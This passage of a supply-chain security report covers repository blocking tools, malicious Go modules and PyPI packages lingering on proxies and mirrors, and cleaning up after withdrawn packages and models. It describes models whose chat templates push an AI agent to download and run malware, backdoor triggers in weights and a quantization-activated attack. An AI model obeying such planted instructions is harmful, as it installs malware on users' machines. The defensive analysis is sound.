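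The 90-day default would easily have covered both malicious LiteLLM releases, which people noticed within about 80 minutes, but it is much less suitable for ordinary vulnerabilities, which can remain unknown for years. Companies can extend the period to as much as 1,000 days, though this takes more storage and may slow scans. The extension seems worthwhile at least for repositories that supply production servers, where an artifact can be in constant use without anyone downloading it again.

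Some companies run Xray on a network without internet access, so its database changes only when an administrator downloads and installs an update. If that happens once a month, a retroactive block can come a month late, even though Xray re-checks the stored artifacts after each update.

Artifactory can combine several repositories behind one address, which JFrog calls a *virtual repository*. JFrog warns that if one of them doesn't use Curation, it may supply a package that Curation has blocked in another. JFrog's guide is inconsistent about whether Artifactory keeps searching after a block, but it recommends having only one remote repository for each public registry and using Curation on all remote repositories. Artifactory also searches local repositories first, so a copy that an engineer uploaded there needs a separate Xray policy.

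JFrog's *On-Demand Curation* describes a service that has Xray scan artifacts outside JFrog's public catalogue, including container images, when somebody requests them. The service works only for indexed repositories, needs the setting for cached packages, and leaves out vulnerabilities that have no CVE identifier. The first request for a very large image can time out, and the service keeps the scan result for only an hour, so a build that retries once a night could time out every time.

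### When the check fails or somebody turns it off

A repository that depends on a separate policy server may block downloads when that server is unavailable. Kahan (2023) says in *XRAY*, a JFrog support article, that Artifactory refuses downloads by default when Xray is down. Sonatype's *Managing the Quarantine* describes a similar default for Firewall, which quarantines newly requested components if it can't reach the policy server. Both defaults protect against malware, but they also mean that a fault in a security tool can stop every build in the company.

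Administrators can reverse these defaults to keep builds running. Sonatype's *Docker Images May Bypass Firewall Quarantine During Concurrent Pulls* describes one consequence. When two people request the same new container image, the second request waits for Firewall to finish analysing the first. If the analysis takes too long, the second request stops waiting. In fail-open mode, which allows access when Firewall can't determine an image's status, the second person then receives the image even if it is malicious. Large images seem especially likely to cause this because they take longer to analyse.

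If a fault causes an evaluation to fail, Cloudsmith leaves the package in its current state. A quarantined package therefore stays quarantined, as a company would want after a retroactive block, but a new package becomes available if its first evaluation fails. Cloudsmith retries up to three times and then waits for the next event or the daily evaluation, so a malicious package could remain available for up to a day.

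Some settings remove many blocks at once. Turning off quarantine for a Sonatype repository releases all its quarantined components, and turning it back on doesn't quarantine them again unless someone newly requests them. JFrog's *Advanced Settings* includes a switch for self-hosted servers that allows downloads of all artifacts Xray has blocked. An administrator who uses either setting to get one urgent build working might also release malware to everyone else.

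Official troubleshooting advice can have the same effect. Sonatype's *Troubleshooting Can't obtain quarantine status Error with Nexus Firewall for Docker* recommended disabling Firewall's audit and quarantine function for the affected repositories as a temporary workaround for a network bug, which Sonatype fixed in Nexus 3.86.0. Before following this advice, a company would have needed to list what was in quarantine and delete anything dangerous.

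Bugs can undermine a block even when nobody changes a setting. JFrog lists past versions of Xray that treated some valid licences as expired and disabled all of Xray's functions. The release notes in JFrog's *Xray* describe more recent bugs, fixed in May 2026. One could make re-evaluation fail for a malicious package that an earlier scan had recorded under its public name. Another changed a rule's package type to "Generic" when a user saved the rule to block a Hugging Face model, which probably kept the rule from matching the model.

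Blocks already in force failed in Nexus Repository in 2023. Versions 3.57.0 and 3.58.0 reset the date from which a component's quarantine applied. Sonatype explains that restarting the server after the update then released components from quarantine. Developers could download them without any warning that their status had changed.

Sonatype withdrew both versions, and *Critical fix for Nexus Repository 3.57.0 or 3.58.0 + Repository Firewall* (Whitehouse, 2023) announced corrected ones on 21 July. To restore the old quarantines, an administrator had to install a corrected version, add a line to the configuration file and run a repair task by hand. A company can test for this kind of failure by keeping a harmless package on its blocked list and trying to download it after every upgrade and restart.

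## Copies that remain after a takedown or a block

When people say that a malicious package or model is "gone", they may mean that its source code has disappeared, that nobody can download it, or that nobody runs it. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. A company that closes an incident because GitHub deleted a repository knows only that the source code has disappeared.

In Go, a programming language common in server software, separate companies host the source code and the downloads. Developers publish packages, which Go calls *modules*, on sites such as GitHub. When someone installs a module, Go downloads it by default from proxy.golang.org, a Google server that keeps cached copies. A malicious module can therefore remain available to install after GitHub deletes it.

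### Malicious Go modules that outlived their GitHub repositories

Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, measured how often this happened in a two-wave attack campaign in March and May 2025. The attackers copied legitimate modules, hid code in them that downloads and starts another program, and republished them under their own accounts. The hidden code runs as soon as a program imports the module.

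The researchers first searched GitHub by hand. Fake accounts had starred the malicious repositories to make them look popular, so the researchers followed these accounts from one repository to the next and found 2,113. They then turned to Google's public index of the module versions on its proxy, which had more than 12 million entries for the year to July 2025. They kept modules that shared a name with another owner's module and had first appeared since March, which left 60,232 candidates. A scanner that reconstructs hidden commands flagged 2,297 of these, and the researchers discarded eight as legitimate installation scripts, leaving 2,289 malicious versions.

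By August, 1,586 of these versions (69.3%) no longer had a repository on GitHub. The researchers had downloaded the code in July, and Google's proxy supplied at least 1,577 of them (99.4%), according to their logs. The other nine came from GitHub, which the researchers used when a download from the proxy failed.

The 99.4% figure shows that in July the proxy already had copies of nearly all the versions that GitHub lacked in August. Some of the repositories were probably still on GitHub in July, as the nine must have been. The researchers did not systematically query the proxy again, so the figure doesn't show that it was still serving the copies in August.

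More direct evidence comes from the 390 modules that both the manual search and the index search found. Of these, 74 were already missing from GitHub in June. The proxy served all 74 in July, so they could still be downloaded after their source had gone. The study covers only one campaign, however, and a gap of about a month.

The attack also became harder to investigate because the repositories disappeared. In August, someone working only from GitHub could have inspected the source of 703 of the 2,289 versions. The manual search had found only 17% of them. Bae and Yagemann therefore recommend using the proxy's records to list affected versions, and GitHub as an extra source where the repositories still exist.

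After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories and the Go team withdrew 1,377 module versions from the proxy. If all of those versions were among the 2,289, about 900 are unaccounted for. The researchers suggest that Google publish a machine-readable record of every withdrawal, with the module, version and date, which would let readers check this. They did not measure how many people had installed the modules, and they could not see downloads through companies' private proxies.

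### Why the Go proxy keeps deleted code

The proxy is designed to keep these copies. A Go project records the version and hash of each module it depends on, so that later builds use the same code. If the only copy were on GitHub, an author who deleted a repository would break the builds of everyone who depended on it. The proxy prevents this by storing a version when someone requests it and continuing to serve that copy. Google's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* explains that a bad release may therefore remain available after its author removes it or deletes the whole repository.

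An author can discourage use of a bad version by *retracting* it, which means publishing a new version that contains a retraction notice. The Go software then hides the old version, much as pip skips a yanked release. Retraction is useful when the author made an honest mistake, but in the 2025 campaign the attackers owned the modules and had no reason to retract them.

Google does not accept ordinary requests to remove modules cached by its Go proxy. It has a separate address for reports of malicious modules, and the withdrawal of 1,377 versions shows that the Go team acts on such reports. The proxy also keeps a module only temporarily if it cannot find a suitable licence, so some copies expire without a report. This probably offers little protection against malicious copies of legitimate modules, since an attacker can copy the licence file too.

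The proxy keeps deleted modules by default so that builds stay reproducible. That is a poor reason to keep serving a module confirmed to be malicious, because no honest project benefits from reproducing a build that includes it. Investigators may still need the file, but the proxy doesn't have to offer it to every developer.

Google's checksum database records the hashes of module versions and is append-only, so a malicious version's hash stays there after a withdrawal, even if the proxy no longer has the code. A company can still use that hash to check an old copy on its own server.

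### Malicious packages on PyPI mirrors

PyPI stores packages itself, so a takedown there removes the main download source. But universities and companies also run public *mirrors*, which copy PyPI's packages and are often faster for users nearby. Each mirror has to remove its own copy of a malicious package, and it may not do so when PyPI does.

Guo and colleagues looked for malicious packages on six mirrors in China with PyGuard, the detector they had developed.

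| Mirror | Malicious packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1,225 | 1,650 |
| Douban | 1,219 | 1,649 |
| Tsinghua University | 1,039 | 2,010 |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,034 | 2,005 |
| Huawei | 2 | 5 |
| Aliyun | 1 | 3 |

The study reports over 4,500 malicious packages. The counts in the table add up to 4,520, so the total apparently counts a package once for every mirror that had it. Tencent and Douban have almost the same counts, as do the two universities, which suggests that each pair held mostly the same packages. If so, there were probably about 1,200 to 2,300 different packages.

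The study was published in 2026, but the team tested PyGuard on new PyPI packages and examined the mirrors from March to June 2024. PyPI has since introduced status markers that mirrors can read automatically, so the situation may have improved. Tsinghua and Tencent confirmed the problem and removed the packages after the team contacted them.

The Huawei and Aliyun mirrors had only three malicious packages between them, so a mirror evidently doesn't have to accumulate a thousand such packages. These two may have deleted files whenever PyPI did, while the other four mainly added new ones. Or Huawei and Aliyun may never have copied most of the malicious packages.

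According to the study, the packages left on the mirrors had more than 200,000 downloads, but it does not report how many of those came from the mirrors or happened after PyPI's takedown. The study's figures for other malicious packages came from PyPI's own download data, which would not include downloads from mirrors. The 200,000 downloads are therefore weak evidence that the leftover copies caused harm.

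Still, a single installation can cause harm. Of the malicious packages that the team newly found on PyPI, 94.4% ran their code during installation. A developer whose pip downloads from a mirror might install such a package long after PyPI had removed it. If a company's private repository fetches packages from a mirror, an administrator might delete the malicious copy, only for the repository to download it again at the next request.

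The order in which researchers report malware can further delay its removal from mirrors. The PyGuard team contacted the mirrors only after PyPI had confirmed and removed the packages, which avoided spreading unconfirmed accusations but kept the mirrors from acting sooner. Researchers could shorten the delay by contacting the major mirrors as soon as PyPI confirms that a package is malicious.

### A malicious model that stayed on Ollama

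Malicious models can also remain available on another service, usually because someone uploaded them there separately. One of the timdedid models, which are designed to make an AI agent download and run a script, was available on both Hugging Face and Ollama.

On 29 November 2026, KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled all five Mir2k and timdedid repositories, but Ollama still listed `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber` and showed 173 downloads for it. KIberblick requested the model's *manifest*, a short list of its files and their hashes. The model file's SHA-256 hash matched one in Düzgün's analysis, which is good evidence that Ollama was listing the same file. KIberblick did not test whether the model could still be downloaded.

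The Hugging Face versions were called `qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored`, `qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED` and `qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED-2`, so the name alone would have been a poor way to find copies. ThreatRoundup reports that the three files were byte-for-byte identical. One hash was therefore enough to find the same file under four names on two services.

Hugging Face cannot disable a model on Ollama, so whoever finds a malicious model has to report it to each service. A company that blocks the Hugging Face repositories also has to block the Ollama repository and look for copies that employees have already downloaded from either service.

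### References to flagged models

Finding out whether anyone still runs a withdrawn artifact is much harder. Public registries can count downloads, but they cannot detect a model in a company's container image or a program that loads it from a local cache. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as public code that mentions a model's name.

Nguyen and colleagues collected this evidence for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the exact model names, used Hugging Face tags to find derivative models, and looked for the names in *Spaces*, web applications that people host on Hugging Face.

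| Where they looked | What they found | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories | Whether anyone runs the code |
| Derivative models | 419, made from 136 flagged models | Whether they have the same flaw |
| Spaces | 1,239 that refer to 657 flagged models | Whether the application loads the flagged file |

The study's figures show how widely flagged models had spread, and therefore how much might remain after a takedown. The derivative models, for example, would stay online because each has its own repository. The study did not track models after a takedown.

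Most scanner warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not counts of malicious models. Even a model that performs hidden actions may be a harmless demonstration. In an Ars Technica story reposted by l33tdawg (2024), JFrog said it had found roughly 100 such models on Hugging Face but considered only 10 "truly malicious".

A reference in code doesn't prove use either. The most frequently mentioned model in the study, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is a tiny image generator that Hugging Face made for testing software. Developers mainly use it in automated tests. Removing it might make those tests fail, but few production services are likely to depend on it.

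Nguyen and colleagues also examined a smaller sample of code that is more likely to matter in practice, 1,156 non-test Python files, to see how it loaded the flagged models. For several major machine-learning libraries, they found 553 places where the code appeared to load a model in a way that exposed it to the reported flaw. Of these, 533 involved formats such as pickle. Among those 533, 272 used a loading function without suitable protection, and 261 left out or switched off an available protection.

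This count of 261 is better evidence of risk than the 21,313 references in the full GitHub search, but it comes from reading code, not from watching programs run. Some of the 261 may be safe in practice, because newer versions of a library can switch on a protection that the developer didn't mention.

The study probably misses many other uses. A search for exact names cannot find a program that builds the model's name from several parts or reads it from a private settings file. It also doesn't cover companies' internal code, where most commercial use is. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many organisations run flagged models.

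None of the recurring code patterns in the study checked the model's hash or origin before loading it. Some checked for a cached copy, but only to decide whether to download another. A program that follows these patterns would not alert its owner that Hugging Face had withdrawn the model.

### The sentiment classifier and its 24 derivatives

The sentiment classifier lxyuan/distilbert-student shows what a takedown could leave behind. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it on GitHub and 82 Spaces that used it. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 derivative models with 11,925 downloads in total, just over half the downloads for all 419 derivatives in the study.

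If Hugging Face disabled the classifier, the 24 derivatives would remain available under other names and owners. A company that blocked the classifier by name would still allow the derivatives, unless its block also followed the tags that identify a model's parent. Those tags depend on what each derivative's creator declares, so there may be more derivatives that nobody has linked to the classifier.

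The study suggests that the original vulnerability may have spread to the derivatives. Only four of the 24 have moved to safetensors. Hugging Face had no scan results for most of the 24, but several had warnings about their pickle files.

The warnings are weak evidence that the fine-tuned models inherited malicious code. Fine-tuning loads a model's weights into memory, changes them and saves them to a new file. The program that saves the new pickle file normally writes its instructions, so malicious instructions in the original file usually wouldn't carry over. They would already have run on the computer of the person doing the fine-tuning, which is a serious problem for that person but doesn't by itself make the new model malicious. In this case there is also no published evidence of malicious code in the original.

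In the study's wider data, most warnings appear to have little to do with a model's parent. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, but only 57 of these had a flagged parent. Most of the others were probably flagged because their creators saved them in a risky format. Of the 419 derivatives of flagged models, 43 were also flagged. The true number could be higher because some derivatives had never been scanned.

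A false alarm about one model can also recur in models derived from it. For example, a derivative of YOLO11 saved in the same way as the original would probably trigger the same false warning.

### Which flaws pass to derivative models

An exact copy has every flaw of the original, whatever its name. Whether a derivative has a given flaw depends on where the flaw is and which parts of the model its creator reused.

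| Flaw in the original | After fine-tuning and saving to a new file | After conversion to another format |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | Normally gone | Gone, if the new format is safetensors or GGUF |
| Malicious chat template | Present if the creator reused the template | Present if the converter copied the template |
| Program hidden after the weights in a GGUF file | Normally gone | Normally gone |
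| Hidden trigger in the weights | May survive | Probably survives |

Chat templates are easy to overlook because they don't belong to any one format. Düzgün points out that models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have them too, usually in a separate file. A developer who converts a model to safetensors to avoid executable code could keep a malicious template by copying the other files across. The weights file would be safe to load, but the template could still give an AI agent false instructions.

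A program hidden after the weights is less likely to survive conversion, because conversion software reads only the weights that the header describes. Safetensors also protects against this method, because its loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end.

A derivative can therefore keep one part of an attack and lose another. The attack in Mir2k's models needed both a hidden program and a template that made the model print a command to start that program. A derivative might have only the template, and on most computers the command would find nothing to run. But according to ThreatRoundup, the final version of the command searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file and took the program from that file. If the original model was still on the computer and was the largest such file, the derivative's command could still start the malware.

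Hidden triggers are the flaws most likely to pass to derivative models, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and may not change the part that contains the trigger. A company should therefore treat a derivative of a model with a confirmed trigger as suspect until someone has tested it. If the original model's flaw was malicious pickle code, inspecting the derivative's file and template may be enough, unless the derivative is only a repackaged copy of the original.

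Converting a model can also expose a flaw that was not apparent before. Developers often compress a model by *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that uses the small rounding errors from compression to hide harmful behaviour in the full-precision model until somebody converts it to a compressed GGUF version. Someone who tested only the original could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the compressed version was harmful.

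A clean test of a full-precision model doesn't show that its compressed copies are free of flaws. Testers need to examine the version the company runs, at the same level of compression. This can be a lot of work for a popular model, because other people may have published compressed versions in many sizes.

### Why hash lists miss altered copies

A list of known malicious hashes worked well for the Ollama copy because timdedid had uploaded the same file each time. Changing one word of the model's description inside the GGUF file would have changed the hash without altering the weights or the malicious template, so KIberblick's comparison would have found no match.

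Users can bypass a hash list without meaning to. If ten people compress the same model at different levels, they produce ten files with different hashes, none of which match an advisory that lists only the original file's hash.

Attackers can make hashes less useful on purpose, as they did in the Go campaign. The modules downloaded a second program from the attackers' servers. Bae and Yagemann found that the Linux version of this program always had the same hash, but the Windows version's hash changed daily on a repeating 31-day cycle. A company that blocked only one day's Windows file would have missed the files for the rest of the month.

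Other features of the campaign changed much less. The commands in all 2,289 malicious module versions led to 20 domains, and their download addresses followed the same pattern. Searching network logs for those domains could have revealed an infection even when a file's hash was new. The researchers' scanner similarly found the modules by reconstructing the download commands instead of looking for known files.

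A company can compare a model's weights instead of the whole file. This would recognise a GGUF model after someone had changed its description or removed a hidden program, because neither change affects the weights. It would not reliably recognise a fine-tuned or compressed copy, whose weights are different. To find a malicious template, it is better to search for its distinctive text, which can appear in any format.

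None of these methods is a good substitute for knowing where a model came from. Suppose a company's engineers fine-tuned a downloaded model, compressed it and saved it as `reviews-v2.gguf`. If researchers later found a hidden trigger in the original, only the company's own records could show that its file was derived from that model.

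## Replacing a withdrawn model or package

A block stops new downloads, but it doesn't remove copies already in use, and the company's software still needs a replacement. Replacing a vulnerable package may take an afternoon, while replacing a model with a hidden trigger can take weeks. If malware ran, the company also has to investigate a possible break-in.

### The order of the clean-up

If the withdrawn model or package contained malware, a company can't safely skip any of these steps until it knows whether the malicious code ran. If it had an ordinary vulnerability and there is no sign of an attack, the company can usually skip the investigation and keep its existing credentials.

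| Step | Malware | Ordinary vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the running copies | At once | Can often wait for the fix |
| Preserve evidence | Yes, before anyone deletes files | Only if there are signs of an attack |
| Decide whether malicious code ran | Yes | Only if there are signs of an attack |
| Replace exposed credentials | Yes, unless the company can rule out that the code ran | Only if there are signs of an attack |
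| Install a substitute | Yes, on a rebuilt machine if the code ran | Yes, on the existing machine |
| Verify | No copies remain, old credentials fail and the substitute works | No old versions remain and the substitute works |

JFrog describes a vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. In versions before 0.2.72, a malicious chat template could run Python code when the library loaded a model. A company that had loaded only its own models could just update the library. If it had loaded someone else's model with an old version, it would need to read that model's template before updating and, if the template was malicious, investigate its systems for malware.

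With malware, doing the steps in the wrong order can cause further damage. The Windows program hidden in Mir2k's models marks its own process as critical, so ending the process crashes the computer. A scheduled task also restarts the program every ten minutes. KIberblick therefore advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer from the network without ending the process. A crash could also destroy evidence in the computer's memory.

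KIberblick also warns against deleting a model file before anyone has decided whether it is needed as evidence, while ThreatRoundup tells readers to delete the malicious models. Deletion is sensible for a home user who has no investigator to call. A company should move one copy to restricted storage and record where the file came from.

To decide whether the code ran, investigators need to know what starts it. Loading a Mir2k model doesn't start the hidden program, so they can look for the file `d.exe` in the temporary folder and a folder called `ollie`. For the timdedid models, they should also read the AI agent's command logs. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so a company that installed that version on a working build server should assume that the code ran.

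Staff should replace credentials from a clean device, since malware that records keystrokes would capture the new passwords too. KIberblick also recommends ending active login sessions and quickly checking whether the company must report a data breach under EU privacy law.

### Finding every copy

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, usually in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. A company with an SBOM for every program can search them all for LiteLLM 1.82.8 without opening any container images. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that SBOMs omit too much about AI systems, including where a model's training data came from and how people have fine-tuned the model. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) adds this information.

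An SBOM made during a build can omit a model that the program downloads when it starts. JFrog can search its repositories for artifacts that contain a particular component, and it can produce an SBOM for a running image. Neither method is likely to find a model that an engineer downloaded to a laptop through a web browser.

To find those copies, the company has to search disks by hash. Hashing every large file on every computer is slow, but an exact copy has the same size as the original, so the search can skip files of any other size.

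The company should also search its source code for every place the model is named, to find the programs that will need a substitute. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied GitHub commits that moved applications away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers edited source code in 94% of these changes, and in 26% they had to change the model's name in three or more files.

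### How complete inventories of models are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. It used an open-source tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for each model and score its completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100.

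Every AIBOM had the model's name, a version and a package URL, which is enough to look for a model named in an advisory. But only 39% listed any datasets, 17% described technical limitations, and 0.2% had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text.

The tool may have caused some of these gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every AIBOM, although some publishers must have described what their models were for. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study by D'Avino and colleagues that traced 99% of the fields missing from its own AIBOMs to the model's documentation page. Either the page lacked the information or the generator didn't use the section containing it. A better generator could fix only the second problem.

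A clean-up team also needs to know how one model was made from another, because this affects which flaws the new model inherits. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for this information were empty. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of traceable chains of models from 31,795 to 131,788. The predictions could help a company choose which models to test first, but they don't prove how a model was made.

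Companies may also lose track of the models in their own software. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Projects changed their models about a third as often as their libraries, and tended to add new models without removing old ones. They were also less likely to document a model change than a library change. A program could therefore still contain a withdrawn model when its current developers believe it uses something else.

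None of these studies examined companies' private inventories. A company that records the source, commit and hash of every model at download could do much better than the public figures, but only if the records predate the incident.

### Returning to an earlier package or moving to a patched one

A package is usually easy to replace because other versions offer nearly the same functions. The company can return to the last clean release if an attacker hijacked a legitimate project, or move to the patched release if the package has a vulnerability. A package that an attacker created has no trustworthy version, so developers have to find another package or write the function themselves.

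Suppose a company's build server installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on 24 March 2026. The work might look like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Search lock files, container images and the private repository for 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and block both | Platform team |
| Disconnect the build server and copy its disk and logs | Security team |
| List every credential the server could reach and replace each one | Security team and the owners of the accounts |
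| Set up a new build server | Platform team |
| Pin LiteLLM to 1.82.6 and rebuild the affected images | Developers |
| Test the service, search again for the malicious versions and confirm that the old credentials fail | Developers and security team |

The change to LiteLLM itself may be a single line, but replacing the credentials will probably take much longer, because one build server can have access to several teams' cloud accounts, source code and publishing tokens.

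The company could not stay on 1.82.6 indefinitely. That release was free of the malware, but it probably still had LiteLLM's separate configuration vulnerability, since the advisory lists 1.83.0 as the fixed version. Using 1.82.6 was reasonable on 24 March because 1.83.0 didn't exist yet and a vulnerability is less urgent than active malware. After LiteLLM published 1.83.0 on 30 March, the company's developers should have moved to it. They could have made this second update without another investigation or new credentials, unless somebody had exploited the vulnerability.

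### Rebuilding a model file when the weights are sound

If the file is dangerous but the weights are not, a company can copy the weights into a new file. For a pickle file, this normally means converting it to safetensors. The conversion program has to read the old file, so an engineer should run it on an isolated machine with no credentials.

Düzgün's gguf-radar can do this for GGUF files. It removes hidden data from four places. Attackers have used two of them, and Düzgün demonstrated the other two in a laboratory. The tool can't be a complete safeguard, because it doesn't change the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, and a rebuild that preserves every weight would preserve that malware too. The malware would do nothing until another program extracted and ran it.

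KIberblick hadn't tested gguf-radar and noted that the tool's code had been public only since 27 November. It recommended reading the code first and running the tool in isolation.

A company can also leave the file unchanged and override its template when loading the model. ThreatRoundup recommends starting the model with llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option, which loads a template the company has reviewed. This would disable the false instruction in the timdedid models, but it would leave the Windows program inside a Mir2k file. Everyone who runs the model would also have to remember the option, so a rebuilt file is safer to share.

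A new template needs testing even if the weights are the same, because it changes the text the model receives. A checking tool listed on PyPI runs a template on sample conversations in both llama.cpp's template engine and the standard Jinja2 engine, and reports any differences. Its developers warn that people who publish compressed models often edit the templates, sometimes by accident.

Suppose three employees use one of Mir2k's models to draft text on their laptops. They and their colleagues could divide the work as follows:

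1. The IT team searches computers and file servers for the model's hash and disconnects any machine with traces of the Windows program.
2. The security team keeps one copy as evidence and handles the disconnected machines as malware cases.
3. A machine-learning engineer looks for the same model from its original publisher, preferably as an official GGUF file.
4. If there is no other source, the engineer rebuilds Mir2k's file in isolation and gives it a reviewed template.
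5. The employees try the new file on their usual tasks, and the engineer records its source and hash before adding it to the private repository.

The fourth step, rebuilding, is a last resort here because perhaps nobody outside the Mir2k account knows what happened to the weights. It makes more sense for a company's own fine-tuned model that someone packaged badly. It doesn't help when there are no weights to save, as with the fake Llama model that the ARTEX agent published.

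### Replacing a model with flawed weights

When the flaw is in the weights, saving them in a new file doesn't remove it. The company has to retrain the model and show that the flaw is gone, or use a different model. Either option changes the model's behaviour, so the company also has to review the prompts, thresholds, fine-tuned versions and tests it built around the old model.

Kim's study gives an idea of the coding needed to replace a model. It covers hosted models that their providers retired, not models withdrawn because of a flaw, but applications that used them still had to switch to a replacement.

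| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to a model | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The figure for fine-tuned models is the least certain, because it comes from only 62 cases. Counting lines also leaves out most of the retraining and testing. Some developers may not have tested much, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. In one application, an error handler hid the missing model and identified every dog to users as a golden retriever.

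Even a newer model from the same family can lose abilities that an application depends on. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) used the same prompts to have successive models grade how relevant a text was to a search query, then compared their grades with human grades. With one prompt, 28% of grades went from right to wrong when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, compared with only 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash.

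Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the figures match their accuracy results only if they are shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right 56% to 60% of the time, and its replacement, GPT-5 Mini, 36% to 39%. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that the older model had got right.

Going back to an older model can be just as disruptive. When the researchers replaced Llama 3.1 with Llama 3, 21.8% of the grades went from right to wrong. A company that withdraws a flawed model can't assume that the previous version will work as well, even if it once worked in the same application.

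Other studies found much smaller differences. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared how well three models followed an agent's instructions after attempts to pressure it, and their scores differed by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others. The prompts generally didn't improve the other models' accuracy, but on average it was only 1.4% lower than with their ordinary prompt.

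Individual answers could have changed a lot despite these results, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. Xu and Wu (2026, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*) tested this by asking three GPT models 900 questions, 50 times each. On 300 instruction-following tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. It was reliably better on about 34 tasks and reliably worse on 25. A company whose application depended on those 25 tasks would have a worse product after switching to GPT-5.5, despite the higher score.

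Replacement models often cause problems by formatting their output differently. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on these tasks fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could fail on differences a person might not notice. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found one that wrote JavaScript when the task required Python and another that wrapped its answers in extra data.

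*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio replaces a model. Tursio runs a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats the tests until they all pass. It then checks the current workload for anything the tests missed. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) recommends trying to adapt the prompt to each candidate model before comparing the candidates, since a good model may do badly with a prompt written for another. An application can use several prompts for each user request, and *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing every one.

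A small classifier can take a lot of work to replace, even though it has no prompts to rewrite. Suppose a company sorts customer reviews with a classifier that it fine-tuned from a public model. Researchers then discover that the public model rates any text containing a certain phrase as positive.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Test the fine-tuned classifier for the trigger | Machine-learning engineers |
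| Sort urgent reviews by hand until a replacement is ready | Customer-service staff |
| Choose another public model and fine-tune it | Machine-learning engineers |
| Set a new threshold for sending reviews to staff | Engineers and the customer-service manager |
| Compare the old and new classifiers review by review | Testers |
| Find old reviews that contain the phrase and correct their ratings | Data analysts |
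| Remove the old classifier from servers and update the inventory | Platform team |

The threshold is easy to forget. If the company receives 10,000 reviews a day and staff read every review that scores below 0.3, the old classifier might send them 500. A new one with the same accuracy but slightly lower scores might send them 900, so the manager would need a different threshold or more staff.

The engineers should also check where their training data came from. If they used the old classifier to label some of the reviews, training on those labels could give the new classifier the same flaw. They don't need to replace any passwords, because the old classifier can only produce a score and never had access to other systems.

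## When a copy in use should be blocked automatically

Replacing a flawed package or model can take weeks, but repository software can refuse further downloads of it soon after an advisory appears. Automatic blocking may stop malware from spreading overnight, but it may also break dozens of builds over a false alarm or a vulnerability that nobody could have exploited. Companies that sell repository tools disagree about when to block automatically, and the answer is different for malware and for ordinary vulnerabilities.

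### Sonatype's argument against blocking

Marcus, in *Quarantine after Policy import*, asked on Sonatype's forum whether importing a new policy would quarantine packages that administrators had already released. Sonatype said it would not. Its explanation, together with its answer to dotjem.com about flaws that people discover late, makes an argument in four steps:

1. Once Firewall releases a component, many applications may come to use it.
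2. Blocking it suddenly would disrupt everyone who works on those applications.
3. The repository can't easily show which applications use the component, so it can't show where the flaw matters.
4. The company should therefore deal with the component in each application.

Sonatype has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it recommends its own product, Lifecycle, for the last step, but its reasoning is still worth testing on its merits.

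Wide use is a good reason for caution about blocking, but a repository also holds copies that nobody uses. Sonatype told dotjem.com that an unused component is not an active risk and that clean-up rules will eventually delete it. That is reasonable for a vulnerability, but a malicious copy needs only one new download to do harm, and blocking an unused copy disrupts almost nobody.

Blocking disrupts new downloads but not services that are already running. If the package contains malware, a failed build is better than a successful one, which would put the malicious code on another machine or in another container image. But blocking a package for a vulnerability might stop a build that contains an urgent fix for something else.

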